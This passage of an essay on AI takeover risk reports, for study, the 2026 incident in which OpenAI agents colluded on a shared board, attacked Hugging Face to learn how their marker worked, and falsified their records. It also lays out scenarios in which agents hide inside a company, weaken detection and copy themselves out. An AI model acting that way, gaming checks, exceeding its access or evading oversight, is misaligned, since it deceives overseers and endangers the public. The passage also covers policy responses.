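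There is also no agreed method for making much more capable systems safe. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better grading should help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during an intelligence explosion, but people would need to be able to trust the systems doing the work.

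### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The most detailed evidence about unintended aims comes from a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into vulnerable software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Hundreds of them instead worked together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

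*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. Some tasks in the test were impossible because of an unintentional fault. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system. Around 1,200 agents used this message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments to others.

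Within hours, the agents found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automated marker would also check the record of what they had done and reject those answers. They spent days looking for a way round this. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the marker worked. The agents also developed ways to falsify their own records. Investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined, mostly tests of the method.

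The agents knew the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined in. Some gave up their chance of a good score to run experiments for the group. One refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a version of the findings on the forum LessWrong.

The incident shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves around an aim nobody gave them and pursue it for days, and that a leading company can fail to keep its agents apart. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

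The incident does not show that the agents wanted power. Whenever the investigators saw agents reasoning about falsified records, the agents meant to fool the automated marker, not people. A commenter on Cotra's account of the incident suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may be right, but it is only partly reassuring, because people would have read the same falsified records.

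The investigation also had important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, could remove non-public information, and did not let the investigators run the main model involved. The investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators would need to find the causes, including the ability to run the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data.

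### A takeover that still depends on people

Cotra, one of the three investigators, expresses more alarm in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* than the three did in their joint report. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far the behaviour has come, not the probability of a takeover.

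In Cotra's scenario, AI agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers and weaken the systems that might detect it. Unaware of this, the company keeps buying chips and training better models, and the agents recruit each new model and try to give it the same loyalties. As the company leaves more of its work to AI, the hidden group effectively comes to run the company. If governments and armies rely on the company's models by then, the group may be able to take power from them too. In August 2026, Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover by that date.

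Christiano describes a similar scenario, which Häggström (2026) summarizes in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In it, rogue AI agents gain control of their company and copy themselves outside it. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

Neither scenario requires robots, but both require much more than the agents achieved in July. The agents would have to hold a common aim for months, including through the training of new models, and hide from people who were looking for them. They would also need many people to keep supplying electricity and making repairs, without which the AI systems would soon stop. A disaster that killed or scattered those workers would therefore stop the AI systems too.

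This dependence could let people stop the AI systems, but only if they know something is wrong and can agree on what to do. An electrician at a data centre that seemed to belong to an ordinary company would have no reason to stop work. AI systems could also pay or threaten people to keep working. And if hospitals, banks and armies needed the same systems, switching them off would do serious harm, so governments might hesitate until it was too late.

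The veto weakens as AI needs fewer people. In the debate in Asterisk, Cotra guesses that the present AI population could not survive without the work of tens of millions of people. No conspiracy could secretly coerce that many. If AI needed only a few thousand or a few hundred, willing helpers or frightened captives might be enough. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track this number over time.

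Lee thinks the number will stay high. He accepts that AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Small jobs that machines can't do are also spread all over the world. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, and machines can do 99% of the mining, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

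### After machines can sustain themselves

A takeover could also come later, once machines no longer need people. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines this stage by a "self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems that, together with their chips, power supply and robots, could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

Surviving without people would be far harder for AI than taking over a company. The machines would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. They would also need to discover new science as resources ran short or the environment changed. Knowing how to do all this would not be enough. If people still ran the power stations when disaster struck, the machines might not build enough robots to replace them before the electricity failed.

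A closed production loop would remove one restraint on AI systems, because they would no longer need people to cooperate or even to stay alive. Cotra thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient before it deliberately killed everyone, because otherwise it would destroy itself too. People would also find it harder to resist. If the number of machines doubled every year, destroying half of them would set them back by only a year, while people would take a generation to recover from similar losses.

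Self-sufficient AI systems might still do as people asked, though. The two kinds of takeover could also happen in sequence. AI systems could seize power while they still depended on people, then order those people to build the robots that would replace them.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee, writing in Asterisk, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands or last long enough between repairs. He suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, even with all the machines and textbooks intact.

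Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this unwritten knowledge, and that more capable AI would be better at working things out by trial and error. Her answer is persuasive for jobs in fabs, where the rewards are large, but less so for the thousands of minor suppliers whose work few AI companies will study. She also thinks AI might not need humanoid robots if it could invent tiny self-copying machines, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

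The change would probably be hard to see. Planned Obsolescence predicts a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody can tell whether machines could manage without them. People might therefore keep relying on their veto after they had lost it.

### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines produced nearly everything, a government could fund itself by taxing a few companies. If machines also policed the streets and fought its wars, the government could ignore a general strike and would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

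People could lose control without anyone planning it. Each decision to use AI could be sensible by itself, because the AI was cheaper or made fewer mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the possible end point as permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, though they might still be healthy and rich.

People can hand work to machines and still keep control. A government that lets AI assess everyone's taxes can change its mind while it still has the legal right to decide, staff who understand the system and another way to do the job. The danger comes when it has lost all three. Elections would still give people power that doesn't depend on their work, but only while those in charge of the machines respected the results.

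Oil states are a partial precedent, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing workers. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Many governments that grew rich on oil before their countries had strong institutions have never had to share power. This suggests that much depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

The tasks that machines can't do, which economists expect to slow growth, would also protect people's influence. If machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, employers and states would still need people for the last one, and those people could bargain. Gradual loss of influence is therefore mainly a danger if nearly all work is automated, including physical work, and it would probably take longer than a takeover by software.

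### Power for a few people

A small group could use obedient AI to seize power. Coups normally need many helpers, some of whom may refuse. But military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems, so a handful of people, or even one person, might stage a coup in an established democracy. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises this argument from a 2025 paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

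Making AI follow instructions more reliably would not prevent this and could help the plotters. A developer might also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and automated research could pass that loyalty on to later models, just as it could pass on an unintended aim. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

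An explosion in software alone would concentrate power more than one that depended on factories around the world, because it could happen on existing chips inside one company, within months, with only a few hundred people fully aware of it. It would also turn small leads into large ones. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the present pace.

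An explosion that also needed more chips would be much harder for a small group to control. It would need cooperation from ASML, TSMC, power companies, mines and the governments of the countries they operate in. Any of these could refuse or demand a share of the benefits, and rivals would have years to notice the construction. It could still favour one country over others. If industry doubled every year, a country that started two years before an equal rival would have four times the rival's industrial capacity.

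The contrast would be weaker if software leaked, because stolen models would spread power more widely, though only to the thieves and those they shared with. A company that ran short of chips would also have to deal with the rest of the supply chain. But even the prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that rival states might threaten or attack before the lead became too large to challenge. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them beforehand.

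### How likely is a takeover?

Christiano said in November 2026, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In his interview with Patel a week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers took no precautions that significantly slowed them down.

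Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI, he cited METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He said his main worry for the very short term is the automation of AI research (Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

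These probabilities are an expert's judgement, not a calculation, and they depend heavily on his timeline. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Someone who agreed with him about everything else but thought superintelligence only a third as likely would put the yearly risk at roughly 3%. Accepting Tadepalli's doubts about how fast automated research is speeding up would therefore lower the short-term estimate a lot, but the 20-year estimate less.

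Others think a takeover is unlikely even in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system would have to perform well in less important jobs before anyone gave it much power, so serious faults should show up early. Hospitals and banks buy software in much this way, but the argument fits AI companies less well, because they use new models internally before anyone else does, and in July the agents took access that nobody had given them.

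In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. These figures leave out takeovers that humanity survives. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming, but they could still be right that societies are hard to overthrow.

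Chan and colleagues take the danger very seriously, but they also list reasons why it might not materialise. AI could be superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people time to respond. It could speed up safety research as well as its own development. If many companies and countries have similar systems, that might also stop any one of them from dominating, although the July incident shows that separate agents can work together instead of keeping each other in check.

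### Ways to slow or steer the loop

The cheapest proposal is to make companies report how far they have automated their research. Chan and colleagues want governments and independent auditors to receive standard figures on AI's share of the work, the pace of progress, how spending is split between staff and chips, and incidents involving internal systems. They say current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or do not specify what companies must measure. Auditors might work permanently inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power stations.

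Reports could help settle whether the software loop can sustain itself and would give outsiders some warning, but they would not slow anything down. Voluntary disclosure also has limits. Anthropic, for example, removed much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. After the July incident, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argued that investigators need the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes.

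Governments could also limit the pace directly. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some methods. A monthly limit would require a good way to measure how fast capability is increasing, which doesn't exist yet. METR's figures for Anthropic varied widely depending on how they were calculated, so a company could easily dispute a limit based on such a measure. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could also let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

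Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He argues that if they slowed down later for safety reasons, a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead. According to Constantin, Christiano claims that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks fixing this would take at least months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share his view, but believes a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at those two companies agreed on it.

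OpenAI has shown that a short pause is possible. It says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and resume, no rival had to pause too, and 11 days is very little time for a problem nobody yet knows how to solve.

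A power to halt work in data centres could work even if an AI company didn't cooperate. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause particular automated research jobs, which would do less damage than switching off a whole site that other customers rely on. They also suggest running some tests on networks with no outside connection. A halt is most useful against a takeover that starts inside one company, because the agents still need large, visible data centres. Somebody would have to notice the takeover and halt the work before the agents copy themselves elsewhere.

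In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar had made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The hard part is defining recursive self-improvement. AI that writes code for its successor already contributes to it, so a broad ban would outlaw ordinary work at every leading company. If the law banned only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having someone approve decisions they didn't understand. An American law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue unless their governments agreed to similar restrictions.

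The supply of chips is easier to control, because it depends on so few firms. Governments with influence over ASML and TSMC could limit the growth of computing power, or require a record of where each advanced chip goes, which would help countries check that others were keeping an agreement. Forethought also wants policies on data centres and the chip supply chain in place early, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. But restrictions on new chips wouldn't affect the chips that AI companies and others already have, which might be enough for a software explosion. The restrictions would slow an industrial explosion far more, at least until machines could build lithography equipment without ASML.
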